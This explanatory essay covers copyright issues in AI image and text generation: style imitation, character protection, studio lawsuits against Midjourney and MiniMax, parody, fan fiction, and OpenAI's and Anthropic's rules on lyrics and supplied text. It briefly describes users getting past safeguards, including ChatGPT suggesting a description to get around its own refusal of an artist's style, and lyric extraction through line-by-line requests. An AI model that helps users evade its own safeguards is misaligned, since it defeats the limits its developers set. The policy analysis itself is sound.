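A lyrics filter that compares outputs with a database of songs will catch a recited chorus but miss the same chorus translated into Spanish. It may also block a teacher who pastes in a verse to have its line breaks corrected. Tracking where the text came from would help with both problems. Anthropic instructs Claude to decline disguised variants of lyrics as well as exact ones, while OpenAI lets its models transform lyrics that the user has supplied.

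## Writing in an author's style and redrawing a known character

A user who asks for a cat in the style of Studio Ghibli, or for Darth Vader on a skateboard, wants features that appear across many works, not a new version of one picture. Copyright generally lets anyone imitate the look of a studio's films, but it protects a distinctive character even in scenes its owner never created.

### Photographs redrawn as Ghibli films

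In March 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that could redraw a user's picture in another style. Within days people were turning selfies, pets and famous internet pictures into what looked like frames from films by Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *Spirited Away* and *My Neighbor Totoro*. *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) describes a man who liked the new version of his cat's photo so much that he thought of hanging it on the wall. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a Ghibli-style portrait his profile picture.

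OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a "conservative approach" to artists' styles, under which the model refuses to make an image in the style of a living artist. But the company told reporters that it allowed "broader studio styles". This distinction works badly for Studio Ghibli, because people associate its style with its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who was then 84 and still alive. ChatGPT also applied it inconsistently. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, some test requests for Ghibli pictures produced a copyright warning and others produced the picture.

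Copyright did not require OpenAI to refuse either kind of request. Soft pastels and rounded faces are ways of drawing that anyone may use. But Josh Weigensberg, a lawyer whom O'Brien and Parvini interviewed, points out that people sometimes say "style" when they mean specific elements you could point to in a frozen frame. If ChatGPT had given the cat from Aachen twelve legs and a row of windows, it would have copied the Catbus from *My Neighbor Totoro*.

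The photographs themselves raise a more obvious copyright problem. Users also restyled other people's photographs, including news pictures of the Turkish pistol shooter Yusuf Dikec at the 2024 Olympics and "Disaster Girl", a snapshot of a child smiling in front of a burning house. A redrawn version can keep the framing, angle and light that the photographer chose. A joke among friends carries little practical risk, but a magazine that restyled a news photograph to avoid the licence fee would be in much the same position as the Warhol foundation with its silkscreen of Prince.

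### What makes a character distinctive

US courts protect characters under copyright, although the statute does not list them. The leading test comes from *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about a man who built and sold replicas of the Batmobile, decided by the federal appeals court for the western states. To be protected, a character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be drawn clearly and consistently enough for people to recognise it whenever it appears, and be especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression.

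The Batmobile passed the test, although its design had changed many times, because it was always a bat-like car full of gadgets that Batman used to fight crime. Eleanor, the Ford Mustang that thieves pursue in *Gone in 60 Seconds* and related films, failed the test in the same court in 2025. It was yellow and black in one film, grey and black in another and at one point a rusty wreck, and little set it apart from other fast cars in action films.

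Drawing a character in a new pose makes no difference, because the test depends on traits that stay constant. Matthew Sag considers the protection of characters a legal shortcut. A character is not a separate work, but someone who copies it closely has usually taken a significant part of the works it appears in. With the shortcut, the owner doesn't have to say which film or comic strip the copier used, and a court can disregard differences in the background.

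An invented comic strip shows where the line falls. Its heroine, Sergeant Plover, is a small round bird in a police helmet that covers her eyes. In every strip she arrests the wrong animal, who thanks her for it. Suppose that users ask an assistant for three drawings:

1. "Sergeant Plover on a surfboard."
2. "A cartoon bird who works as a police officer."
3. "A small round bird in a police helmet that covers her eyes, leading a grateful hedgehog to a cell."

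The surfboard drawing would copy the character, even if no strip has shown her near the sea. A bird who is a police officer is only an idea, and an assistant can draw one freely if it makes its own choices about the bird. The request about the hedgehog doesn't name a character, but any drawing that followed it faithfully would show Sergeant Plover, so an assistant that checks only for names would miss the copying.

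### The Snoopy problem

An image model can also draw a known character that the user has barely described. Sag calls the underlying difficulty the Snoopy problem. In 2023 Sag asked the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for Snoopy lying on a red doghouse with Christmas lights. The pictures matched no original that Sag could find, but they were plainly Snoopy and probably infringing. When Sag then tried to get a particular painting by Salvador Dalí, both systems produced images that looked like Dalí's work but nothing close to the painting.

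An image model that trains on thousands of different pictures labelled "Snoopy" learns what they have in common, such as the ears, the nose and the doghouse. Courts also look for consistent traits when they decide whether copyright protects a character, so the model tends to learn what is protected without memorising any single picture. Copies of whole pictures are much rarer. When Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tried to extract the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, they found 109 near-copies among 175 million outputs.

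Image models link pictures to descriptions as well as to names. Without mentioning the street artist Banksy, Sag asked Midjourney for a "black and white stencil little girl reaching for heart-shaped red balloon" and got four pictures strikingly similar to Banksy's well-known mural. That prompt was fairly detailed, but a vaguer one can have the same effect if one famous example dominates the training pictures that fit it. The user may not notice the resemblance and may print the picture on a café menu.

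An assistant can reduce this risk by adding details when a request is vague. If someone asks for a cartoon beagle for a pet shop, the assistant can give the dog brown patches and a collar, and show it doing something other than lying on a kennel. Refusing every request that mentions a famous character would go too far. For example, the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse has been free to use in the United States since 2024, although later designs are still protected.

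### The studios against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in federal court in Los Angeles on 11 June 2025. Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*, calls their suit the first by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company. One of the prompts in their complaint was "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". Warner Bros. also sued Midjourney that September. Midjourney had revenue of about $300 million in 2024 and nearly 21 million users, according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*.

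The studios' complaint shows Midjourney's pictures beside their own. Center for Art Law's *Framing the Future* (2025) explains why the studios call the company, and not just its users, a direct infringer. Users type the prompts, but Midjourney makes the pictures with a system it trained on the studios' works, then displays them and uses them to attract subscribers. The Munich judges reasoned similarly about ChatGPT and song lyrics, and a four-word prompt contributes even less to a picture of Chewbacca than a request for a chorus contributes to the lyrics.

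Midjourney's defence is fair use. Some lawyers also expect the studios to have to litigate each picture separately, because outputs vary. One of them, Randall McCarthy, told Bloomberg that a user may later change a picture, and that nobody is "guilty of infringement before you're done painting" (Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*). This argument is more persuasive about fair use, which depends on the particular use, than about similarity, because the studios can compare every picture of Chewbacca with the same constant traits. It is also hard to call a picture unfinished when Midjourney has already displayed it publicly.

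The case is still in the evidence-gathering stage, and no court has yet decided whether Midjourney infringed. In June 2026 the court gave Midjourney limited access to information about the studios' own use of AI. Midjourney wanted more, arguing that the studios might be doing in private what they were suing it for (Сизов, *Midjourney*, 2026). On 29 September a magistrate judge approved terms under which Midjourney must copy all the image and video data it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model into storage that the studios' lawyers control (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image*, 2026).

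Midjourney has also asked the court to throw out the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement. It relies on the Supreme Court's *Cox* decision and argues that the studios have not alleged any "affirmative encouragement" (MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026)). The studios reply that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Midjourney's motion was still pending in mid-October.

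The same studios also sued MiniMax, a Chinese company whose Hailuo AI service makes short videos, and that case gives some idea of how the motion might go. On 22 May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss it. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that the judge applied the *Towle* test and found that dozens of the characters satisfied it. The opinion reproduced one of the alleged copies, a picture of R2-D2 and C-3PO from *Star Wars*. The studios had alleged that Hailuo often added costumes, accessories and background that the prompt had not mentioned.

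The contributory claim against MiniMax survived because the company had advertised Hailuo with the studios' characters. MiniMax had also sponsored tutorials on making videos such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park," according to the law firm Offit Kurman. The studios will need to show something comparable about Midjourney's marketing. If they can't, they can still claim that Midjourney itself made the copies.

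### Imitating a novelist

A novelist's style, like a studio's, is free for anyone to imitate. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested how well AI can do this. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing and asked them to imitate 50 prize-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Each writer received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

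The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's work. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a narrow set of examples. Each example paired a description of a passage with the passage, so the model learned to turn a description into the author's prose. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage. The percentages for prompted models were calculated from the published odds ratios.

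| | Writers: closer to the author's style | Writers: better written | General readers: closer to the author's style | General readers: better written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Models fine-tuned on the author | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

The odds ratios make the preference look larger than the percentages do. The writers' 74 per cent appears as 8.16 because the calculation divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. The preference for the fine-tuned models is still clear, and they were significantly ahead on style for 26 of the 30 authors. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, compared with about $25,000 for a human writer, although the $81 excludes the work of turning raw output into a publishable book.

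Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that AI can substitute for an author's work without copying the text, and that training a model on one author in order to imitate that author should not be fair use. The study only partly supports this. The human passages were imitations too, so readers never compared a machine's writing with Atwood's own. The study also didn't test whether anyone would buy an imitation instead of Atwood's next novel, and the fine-tuned models produced only one passage for each author.

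The passages may also have involved copying. The researchers found no verbatim copying and little shared wording, with scores of 0.16 to 0.23 on ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many words two texts share in the same order. But the instructions described the content of a real passage by the author in detail, so an output that followed them closely could resemble the beat-by-beat retelling of the Hanne story, which shares few words with the original but may still infringe. The study is therefore good evidence that a low overlap score is a poor guide to whether one text could replace another, but it does not isolate the effect of style.

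An ordinary request to an assistant is closer to the study's prompted condition, in which trained writers strongly preferred the human passages. But the models in the study are old, and current ones may well imitate an author's style better.

### Whether assistants should protect style more than the law does

The illustrator Karla Ortiz, who is suing several makers of image generators other than OpenAI, told O'Brien and Parvini that the Ghibli pictures showed how little OpenAI cares about artists' livelihoods. She also objected that OpenAI was using the studio's name and reputation to promote its products. By early 2023 the name of the Polish fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski was one of the most popular style prompts, and tens of thousands of imitations crowded his own paintings out of search results.

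Consent matters even when no money is at stake. GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons* recounts that during the Ghibli craze, the White House posted a picture in that style of a weeping woman whom immigration officers had arrested. An artist can refuse a commission for such a picture but has no say over an imitation. People also cited Miyazaki's remark that AI animation was "an insult to life itself", but this is weaker evidence because he was responding in 2016 to a demonstration of a writhing, zombie-like body that reminded him of a friend with a disability.

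The main reply is that artists learn by imitation, so a right over style would hurt later artists. Miyazaki acknowledged the influence of the French comic artist Moebius, and Rutkowski's paintings resemble those of J. M. W. Turner. Somebody would have to decide who owns a style that several people developed. Large studios, which hold the biggest catalogues and employ the most lawyers, would probably gain more from such a right than freelance illustrators.

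Defenders of stronger protection answer that scale matters, because a human imitator needs years to learn a style and can then produce only a limited amount of work. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest letting developers train general models on copyrighted books if they stop the models from producing "non-parodic imitations" of individual authors. They concede that users can get around such limits by rephrasing. A complaint on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, shows how easy this can be. ChatGPT refused to make a picture in the style of the photographer Alex Webb, then advised the user to describe the look instead and supplied a description with golden-orange sunlight and dusty haze.

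Even so, the refusal helps keep Webb's name from becoming a common prompt for imitations, which was a large part of Rutkowski's problem, and the user still gets a picture. Sag proposes something similar, in which the system replaces an artist's name with a general description, or accepts the name only when the user combines it with others. It is unclear whether OpenAI still applies its rule. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports tests for sexual, violent, hateful and political images, among others, but none for artists' styles.

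Refusing every request to imitate an author's prose would do more harm than good. Teachers ask for a paragraph in the manner of a living novelist to show a class how the sentences work, and beginners copy writers they admire until they find their own voice. An assistant should help with both, but it should refuse to help with deception, for example when a user wants a novel to sell under a living author's name. For pictures, a developer can reasonably do more than the law requires and offer a description of the style in place of a living artist's name, because the user loses little.

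### Parody

A parody has to borrow enough for its audience to recognise the target. American courts are more likely to allow the borrowing when the parody mocks the borrowed work than when it only uses that work to mock something else. In *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. Penguin Books* (1997), an appeals court blocked a book that retold O. J. Simpson's murder trial in the style of *The Cat in the Hat*, because it mocked the trial and not Dr. Seuss. In *Suntrust v. Houghton Mifflin* (2001), another appeals court lifted a ban on *The Wind Done Gone*, a novel that retold *Gone with the Wind* from the viewpoint of an enslaved woman and attacked its picture of the old South.

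European law is more permissive toward parodies that mock something other than the work they borrow from. *Deckmyn v Vandersteen* (2014) arose when a Belgian politician handed out calendars with a redrawn comic-book cover that mocked the mayor of Ghent. The CJEU held that a parody must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it and be humorous or mocking, but need not be about that work. It added that the comic's owners had a legitimate interest in not being associated with a discriminatory message.

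Suppose a user wants a strip in which Sergeant Plover finally arrests the right animal and the town demands her resignation. The joke mocks the original's fondness for incompetence, so an assistant should help, and a filter that blocked the character's name would hinder it. If the user wants Plover to represent a finance minister, the American fair use defence is weaker because the strip mocks the minister rather than the original. The assistant can still help, since political mockery is valuable and most such strips don't threaten anyone's sales. If the user plans to sell the strip in the United States, the assistant could suggest creating a new bird character instead.

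### Fan fiction

Fan fiction usually puts protected characters in a new plot. Whether that is fair use is largely untested, because owners rarely sue amateurs who share stories for free. They do sue when money is involved. Paramount sued the makers of *Axanar*, a *Star Trek* fan film that had raised more than $1 million from supporters. In 2017 the judge rejected the makers' fair use defence, and the two sides then settled. In 2022 a British court held that a dinner show had infringed copyright in Del Boy, the market trader from the sitcom *Only Fools and Horses*, and was neither parody nor pastiche. The show had new dialogue but used his personality and catchphrases.

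When a fan asks for a story in which Sergeant Plover retires to the coast, an assistant should write it, with new incidents and dialogue and without retelling existing strips. The fan has probably read every strip already and wants more, so the story replaces nothing the fan would otherwise have bought. Assistants need not refuse all fan fiction requests, even though Judge Stein's ruling against OpenAI partly concerned the result of a typical one, an outline for an alternative sequel to *A Clash of Kings*.

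If the fan later wants to sell the story, the assistant can help replace the borrowed elements. E. L. James's *Fifty Shades of Grey* began as fan fiction about the vampire novel *Twilight*, and the published version has different names and no vampires. Changing only the name is not enough for a distinctive character. If Sergeant Plover became Constable Dotterel but kept the helmet over her eyes and the cell full of grateful hedgehogs, she would still be the same character.

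## OpenAI's Model Spec: transforming text the user supplies

Copyright law limits what an assistant may write, but in practice the developer's own rules do more to determine how it responds. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how the models behind ChatGPT should behave. Two of these rules are relevant to requests to rework a text: the assistant should respect creators' rights, and it should comply when a user supplies certain kinds of text and asks for a translation, paraphrase or summary. It is not obvious whether the second rule applies to copyrighted works.

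Both rules are in the version of 27 October 2025, in which OpenAI (2025) acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention neither rule. A larger revision on 29 October 2026 reorganised the guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The revision may still have changed the wording of either rule, so a close reading of them applies only to the 2025 text.

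### The two rules

Every instruction in the Spec has a level of authority. Root-level rules are the highest, and neither users nor businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override them. The lower levels, in descending order, are rules that OpenAI can vary between products, developer instructions, user instructions, and guidelines, which context can override. The rules about creators and supplied text are both at root level.

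The rule on creators is a single sentence requiring the assistant to respect creators' work and "intellectual property rights" while still trying to help the user. In the first of OpenAI's two examples, a user names a song and an artist and asks for the lyrics. The assistant declines to give them in full but offers an analysis of the themes. In the second, a user links to a 2020 news article about COVID and asks to see it. The assistant replies that it can't bypass paywalls and asks what the user wants to know. Neither user has supplied the text or wants it changed, so the examples don't directly address paraphrases or translations.

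OpenAI acknowledges that the public Spec may leave out details, and ChatGPT seems to follow some unpublished ones. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, reported that ChatGPT had begun to decline requests for a famous author's exact style, a kind of request the creators' rule does not mention.

The second rule, "Comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content", is an exception to OpenAI's bans on certain kinds of output. If a user directly provides such content, the assistant should translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, encode, format or correct it, even when it would refuse to produce the same text itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user uploads a directory of former students and the assistant turns it into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, although it would refuse to look up those phone numbers itself.

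Under this exception, the output may contain only material drawn from what the user supplied. The assistant must not fill in missing parts, refine dangerous details or correct instructions for doing harm. It also may not fetch the content itself from a title, reference or web address. The exception covers only "limited requests", a phrase OpenAI does not define. The phrase might exclude a whole novel, or it might just refer to the other conditions.

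OpenAI makes the exception mainly because, when a user already has access to a text, the "incremental risk for harm in transforming it is minimal", and because many simpler tools can translate, encode, format or spell-check it anyway. OpenAI also mentions legitimate work that requires classifying unpleasant material, such as content moderation. It also tells the assistant to presume that users have the right to supply what they paste in, because its terms of use forbid using its services to violate others' rights.

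### Whether the exception covers copyrighted text

The Spec's rules on disallowed content come under three headings:

| Heading | Main rules under it | Exception for supplied text |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content | Sexual content involving minors | No |
| Restricted content | Information hazards (such as instructions for making weapons); targeted political manipulation; creators' rights; privacy | Yes |
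| Sensitive content in appropriate contexts | Erotica and gore; violent extremism; hateful content | Yes |

The creators' rule is the third of the four under "Restricted content", so the natural conclusion is that a text the assistant would otherwise withhold out of respect for its author is restricted content, and that the assistant may transform it if the user supplied it. The privacy rule next to it is worded just as strictly, and the student directory shows that the exception applies there. The presumption about rights supports the same reading, because it would serve little purpose if the exception did not cover copyright. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a user might also need permission to share personal data. But OpenAI goes on to mention "responding to reports on the use of unauthorized content", which sounds like the complaints that copyright owners send.

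The exception for text the user supplies could be read more narrowly, so that it does not cover copyrighted works. OpenAI describes restricted content as content "such as information hazards and sensitive personal data" and does not mention copyright. A recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous whoever wrote it, whereas the only objection to reproducing a novel is the lack of permission. The creators' rule could therefore be a standard of conduct, even though the Spec lists it with dangerous materials. If so, it still applies, because the exception "does not override any policies other than those on restricted or sensitive content". OpenAI also treats disallowed content in disguised form, for example "written backwards, enciphered, in another language", as the content itself. On this reading, a French version of a pasted song would count as the song, and the assistant would have to refuse. When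 two root-level rules conflict, the assistant should default to inaction, which also favours refusal.

The sentence about disguise only stops a user from getting forbidden text by asking for it in French or in code. So if someone names a song and asks for the lyrics in Spanish, the assistant should treat this as a request for the lyrics. But the exception for transforming supplied text expressly permits translation and encoding, and it matters only for outputs that would otherwise be disallowed. If the sentence about disguise also ruled out translating and encoding supplied text, that permission would have no effect.

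The narrow reading is also unworkable if applied strictly, because copyright covers almost everything people write. The assistant could not correct the grammar of a colleague's email or translate a letter from a landlord. A defender could answer that such help disrespects nobody's rights and that the assistant should use its judgment. That is sensible, but the two readings then disagree only where the author might lose something, for example over a paraphrase for publication. The Spec's history doesn't support the narrow reading either, since information hazards, creators' rights and privacy were three consecutive rules in one list when OpenAI introduced the Spec in May 2024, and OpenAI later put all three under "Restricted content".

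The broad reading is therefore better, but it does not allow every transformation, because the exception leaves two other rules in force. One requires the assistant to operate within applicable law, and Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 revision puts more emphasis on legal violations when explaining the purpose of root-level rules. The other forbids the assistant to facilitate illicit behaviour, and it applies when a user reveals an illicit aim, even if the assistant would have given the same help in another context. In OpenAI's example, the assistant should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who merely asks, but not for someone who says they are building one.

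Copyright infringement is presumably illicit in this sense too, though OpenAI's examples are much more serious. A user who pastes in an article and asks for a version that the newspaper won't recognise as its own has revealed an illicit aim, as the bomb-maker did, whereas a request for a paraphrase alone doesn't reveal one.

### Having the text already

The argument that the user already has the text works well for dangerous information. Someone with instructions for making a drug can already follow them, and an assistant that puts them in a table adds almost nothing. Translation adds a little more, since the user may not be able to read the original, but other software would translate it.

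A near-equivalent can also do harm when it is published. A newspaper may lose readers if a subscriber publishes a reworded article, though it loses nothing if the subscriber rewords it at home for private use. The subscriber's access to the article does not reduce that harm and is usually necessary for it, because nobody can closely reword an article they have never seen. Similarly, someone who owns an English novel and wants to sell it in Portuguese lacks only the Portuguese text, which is what readers would pay for. The argument that the user already has the text is therefore good for private reading and study but poor for publication.

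The condition that the output add nothing to what the user supplied is counterproductive for copyrighted text. It makes sense for a weapon recipe, where adding nothing is safest, but a reworked short story that adds nothing takes all of its content from the author. The user would have a stronger legal position if the assistant contributed new incidents or criticism. OpenAI evidently wrote this part of the exception with hazardous information in mind.

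The argument from simpler tools is also stronger for some tasks than for others. The exception permits paraphrasing, but OpenAI leaves it out when listing what simpler tools can do. The omission may be accidental, but simpler tools have in fact paraphrased badly. Older programs for "spinning" articles swapped in synonyms one by one, and in 2021 Guillaume Cabanac and colleagues found published scientific papers that referred to "counterfeit consciousness" where the writers meant artificial intelligence. Text like that is a poor substitute for the original. A current assistant can write a paraphrase that readers would accept in place of the article, so its help makes more difference to the harm than OpenAI's argument implies. The argument is stronger for translation, at least of news and letters, because readers who only want the information will put up with clumsy sentences, though they are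 less willing to do so in a novel.

### Leaving publication to the user

OpenAI would reply that publishing is the user's act and the company deals with it outside the conversation. The model often lacks the context to tell whether a use is authorised, so OpenAI reserves other measures for misuse, such as blocking particular requests and monitoring for unusual activity. It takes the same view of spam and scams, which are hard to prevent through a model's behaviour because they are "about how content is used after it is generated". Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, people who break or circumvent its rules may lose access to its systems.

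Much of this is right. A request to reword an article looks the same whether it comes from the reporter who wrote it, a website licensed to use it, or someone who neither wrote nor licensed it. Monitoring can also reveal patterns that no single conversation would, such as one account rewording 400 articles a day from the same newspaper, even if each request looks innocent.

But relying on complaints works badly for near-equivalents. The newspaper has to find the copy before it can report it, and searching for its own sentences won't find a good paraphrase. The line between writing and publishing is also less clear in US law than in OpenAI's reply, because a paraphrase can infringe before anyone publishes it. And the argument that context is missing fails when the user has stated the purpose in the request.

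The presumption about rights has a similar gap. OpenAI tells the assistant to assume that the user is allowed to provide the content, but not that the user is allowed to publish a new version of it. A subscriber may well be entitled to show an article to an assistant for private study and still have no right to post a paraphrase. An assistant that complies with a rewriting request will often act as if the Spec presumed both rights.

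The Spec also doesn't explain what would defeat the presumption. Suppose a user uploads a novel with someone else's name on the cover and a notice forbidding translation without permission. OpenAI separately tells the assistant to treat instructions in an uploaded file as information, not commands, so the notice doesn't bind the assistant. It is still evidence about who owns the book, but it is weak evidence about whether the user has permission, because a translator with a contract would upload a file with the same notice.

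OpenAI tells the assistant never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. A question about translation rights is about permission rather than intent, but it would serve the same purpose, so a model that follows the Spec would probably avoid it. The ban generally makes sense, since most people who ask an odd question are harmless and resent being interrogated, while dishonest people can lie. It seems too strict for translating a whole book, because an honest user who has never thought about translation rights would learn something from the question. Anthropic treats users' claims to hold the rights differently from OpenAI.

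### An article, a chorus and an unsupplied novel

Suppose a user pastes in the investigation of the Millbrook footbridge and writes, "Reword this for my website." The assistant should comply under the 2025 Spec, because the user supplied the text, the exception lists paraphrasing, and nothing in the request shows that the user lacks permission. But a faithful paraphrase would keep the unchanging rust and the child on the tricycle, and if the user has no licence, publishing it would probably infringe the newspaper's copyright.

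The assistant could do better by starting with a short item of its own: "The inspector of the Millbrook footbridge submitted the same 2017 photograph year after year until the bridge collapsed, the local newspaper reports." It could add a link to the investigation and mention that rewording an article doesn't by itself remove the need for permission, which many website owners don't know. A user who wrote the article or has a licence can then say so and get the closer version.

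The 2026 revision further supports this approach. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which the model is to consider how a user might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences" or a chance to think again, while leaving the decision to the user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the value of care includes attention to the people affected and to professional norms. Journalists who follow up another newsroom's investigation normally credit it, so an assistant that includes the credit in its draft would follow such a norm.

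The song about the porch light is an easier case. If a user pastes in the chorus and asks for it in Spanish, the exception applies and both reasons for it hold. If the user pastes in only the first two lines and asks for the whole song in Spanish, the assistant should translate only those two lines. It may not supply missing parts, a condition that suits lyrics as well as dangerous instructions.

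A licensed lyrics service built on OpenAI's models can also use the exception for supplied text. It can't switch off the rule protecting creators to make the model recite songs from memory, but it can put the licensed lyrics into the conversation and have the model translate them. The exception refers to content from "the user", but OpenAI sometimes uses that word for developers as well.

The last request concerns a hypothetical novel, *The Salt Ledger*, by a living author. A user writes, "Put *The Salt Ledger* into simple English for me, one chapter at a time." The exception does not apply because the user has supplied only the title, not the text, so the assistant must follow the creators' rule instead. That rule clearly excludes reciting the chapters. It also excludes translating them into Portuguese from memory, since a change of language counts as a disguise.

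The Spec is less clear about a retelling in simple English. OpenAI's list of disguises ends in "etc.", which might cover a close paraphrase, but a looser retelling keeps the plot and not the sentences. In the lyrics example, the assistant may discuss themes but not give the full text, and a detailed retelling falls somewhere between the two. The American decision against the simplified children's guides to *Breakfast at Tiffany's* and other novels is more helpful here than the Spec. The assistant should offer a short summary and help with any difficult pages the user pastes in.

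If the user then uploads the whole book, the exception begins to apply, and the assistant may have to write the simplified version it has just refused to write. The effect on the book's author is much the same whether the assistant works from memory or from the upload, since someone ends up with a complete simplified edition either way. The distinction is easier to defend from OpenAI's side, because OpenAI is the source of the copy when its model supplies a novel from memory, whereas an uploaded novel is a copy the user obtained, often by buying it. That justifies helping a reader who struggles with the prose. It is a much weaker reason to help a user who found the file on a pirate site and wants to sell the result. But unless "limited requests" excludes whole books, the 2025 Spec would have the assistant help that user too, as long as the user didn't mention the plan to sell it.

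## Anthropic's instructions to Claude: declining disguised variants

Anthropic's rules for Claude are stricter than OpenAI's and make no exception for text that the user supplies. They are in Claude's system prompt, the instructions that a company places before each conversation. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the 1 September 2026 text for that model, then the company's most capable public one. This prompt applies on Anthropic's website and in its phone apps. Businesses that build on Claude through the API write their own system prompts, so their customers may get different answers.

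Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompt with the one for Fable 5, released in June, and found long new copyright rules about lyrics and pictures. News had broken a few days earlier that two more music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts that the timing was a coincidence.

Anthropic does not give these rules to every model. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) sets out three prompts, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November, for Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. None has a comparable rule on lyrics or drawings. Under all three, Claude should decline only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm", which reciting a chorus would not normally do. A user who asks both models for the same song may therefore get different answers.

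Anthropic may also send either model an "ip_reminder" message when a classifier (a program that screens conversations) flags something. The prompts name this reminder but don't include its wording. Anthropic tells Claude that genuine reminders never loosen its restrictions, so Claude should be suspicious if a user pastes in a notice from "Anthropic" clearing the rights to a song.

The wording may have changed since September. Anthropic announced a new version on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic published a 31,881-character prompt for it at launch, according to the Chinese news report *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (凤凰网, 2026).

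### Lyrics, poems and passages

Under the main rule, Claude may not reproduce lyrics, poems, or any passage of a book or article "in whole or in part". Anthropic then lists some ways of asking for a part: the last lines, the chorus or hook, a melody written out note by note, and lines the user pastes in one at a time and calls their own song.

Suppose the song about the porch light and the moths is a hit. A user types its first line, says it is from a song they are writing, and asks what should come next. If Claude answers "They've had a better year of it than me", the user can keep asking for the next line until they have the whole song. Claude should instead point out that the line belongs to an existing song. An honest songwriter would want to know that, since people do half remember lines and think they wrote them.

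Read literally, the rule also covers a songwriter who pastes in their own chorus for comments. Anthropic presumably means lines that Claude recognises from a published song. Claude should then help with an unpublished song, but it could refuse to help the writer of a famous song with their own words.

Once Claude has declined a request, it must keep declining narrower or reworded versions of it for the rest of the conversation. This is sensible when a user asks for a whole song, then the second verse, then the last word of every line, since these small requests together add up to the song. The protection is limited because the user can open a new conversation. The rule also makes mistakes harder to correct. If Claude wrongly declines to reproduce a poem from 1912 because it is unsure of the date, it may treat the user's correction as another attempt to get around the refusal.

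### The 1929 cut-off

Anthropic lets Claude recite song lyrics and poems first published before 1929, such as a Keats ode or the Italian libretto of a Puccini aria. Claude relies on its own knowledge of the publication date "rather than the person's say-so" and declines when unsure.

The prompt's cut-off date is no longer correct. American copyright in lyrics and poems of this period lasts at most 95 years from publication and runs to the end of the calendar year, so those published in 1930 or earlier have been free to use in the United States since 1 January 2026. Claude should still decline "Singin' in the Rain" (1929) and "I Got Rhythm" (1930) under the prompt, although anyone in the United States may print their lyrics. The cut-off was right in 2024 and will fall another year behind each January unless Anthropic changes it.

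In countries where copyright depends on when the author died, the same date can let through works that are still protected. The German writer Erich Kästner published the poem "Kennst du das Land, wo die Kanonen blühn?" in 1928 and died in 1974, so the poem stays in copyright in Germany until the end of 2044. The prompt would let Claude recite it to a user in Munich, where a court has held OpenAI liable for reciting lyrics.

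The exception also covers only songs and poems, so on a literal reading Claude may recite Keats but not a paragraph of Jane Austen's *Emma*. Anthropic is very unlikely to have intended this. Its rules on pictures are better drafted because they exempt public-domain works without giving a date. Claude may therefore draw Popeye as he first appeared in a 1929 comic strip, but may not recite a song from the same year.

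Refusing to take the user's word is more reasonable for a date than for most things, because a date can be checked and someone who wants a lyric has a reason to lie about its date. But if Claude is unsure and web search is on, it would do better to look the date up than to decline.

### Pasted articles and translations

The prompt has little guidance on the requests that produce most near-equivalents, and no rule on translating, paraphrasing or summarising an article that the user has pasted in. "Reproduce" normally means repeating the words, so the ban would not cover a paraphrase. But the rule against reworded requests suggests that if Claude has refused to provide a song, it should also refuse to provide it in Spanish.

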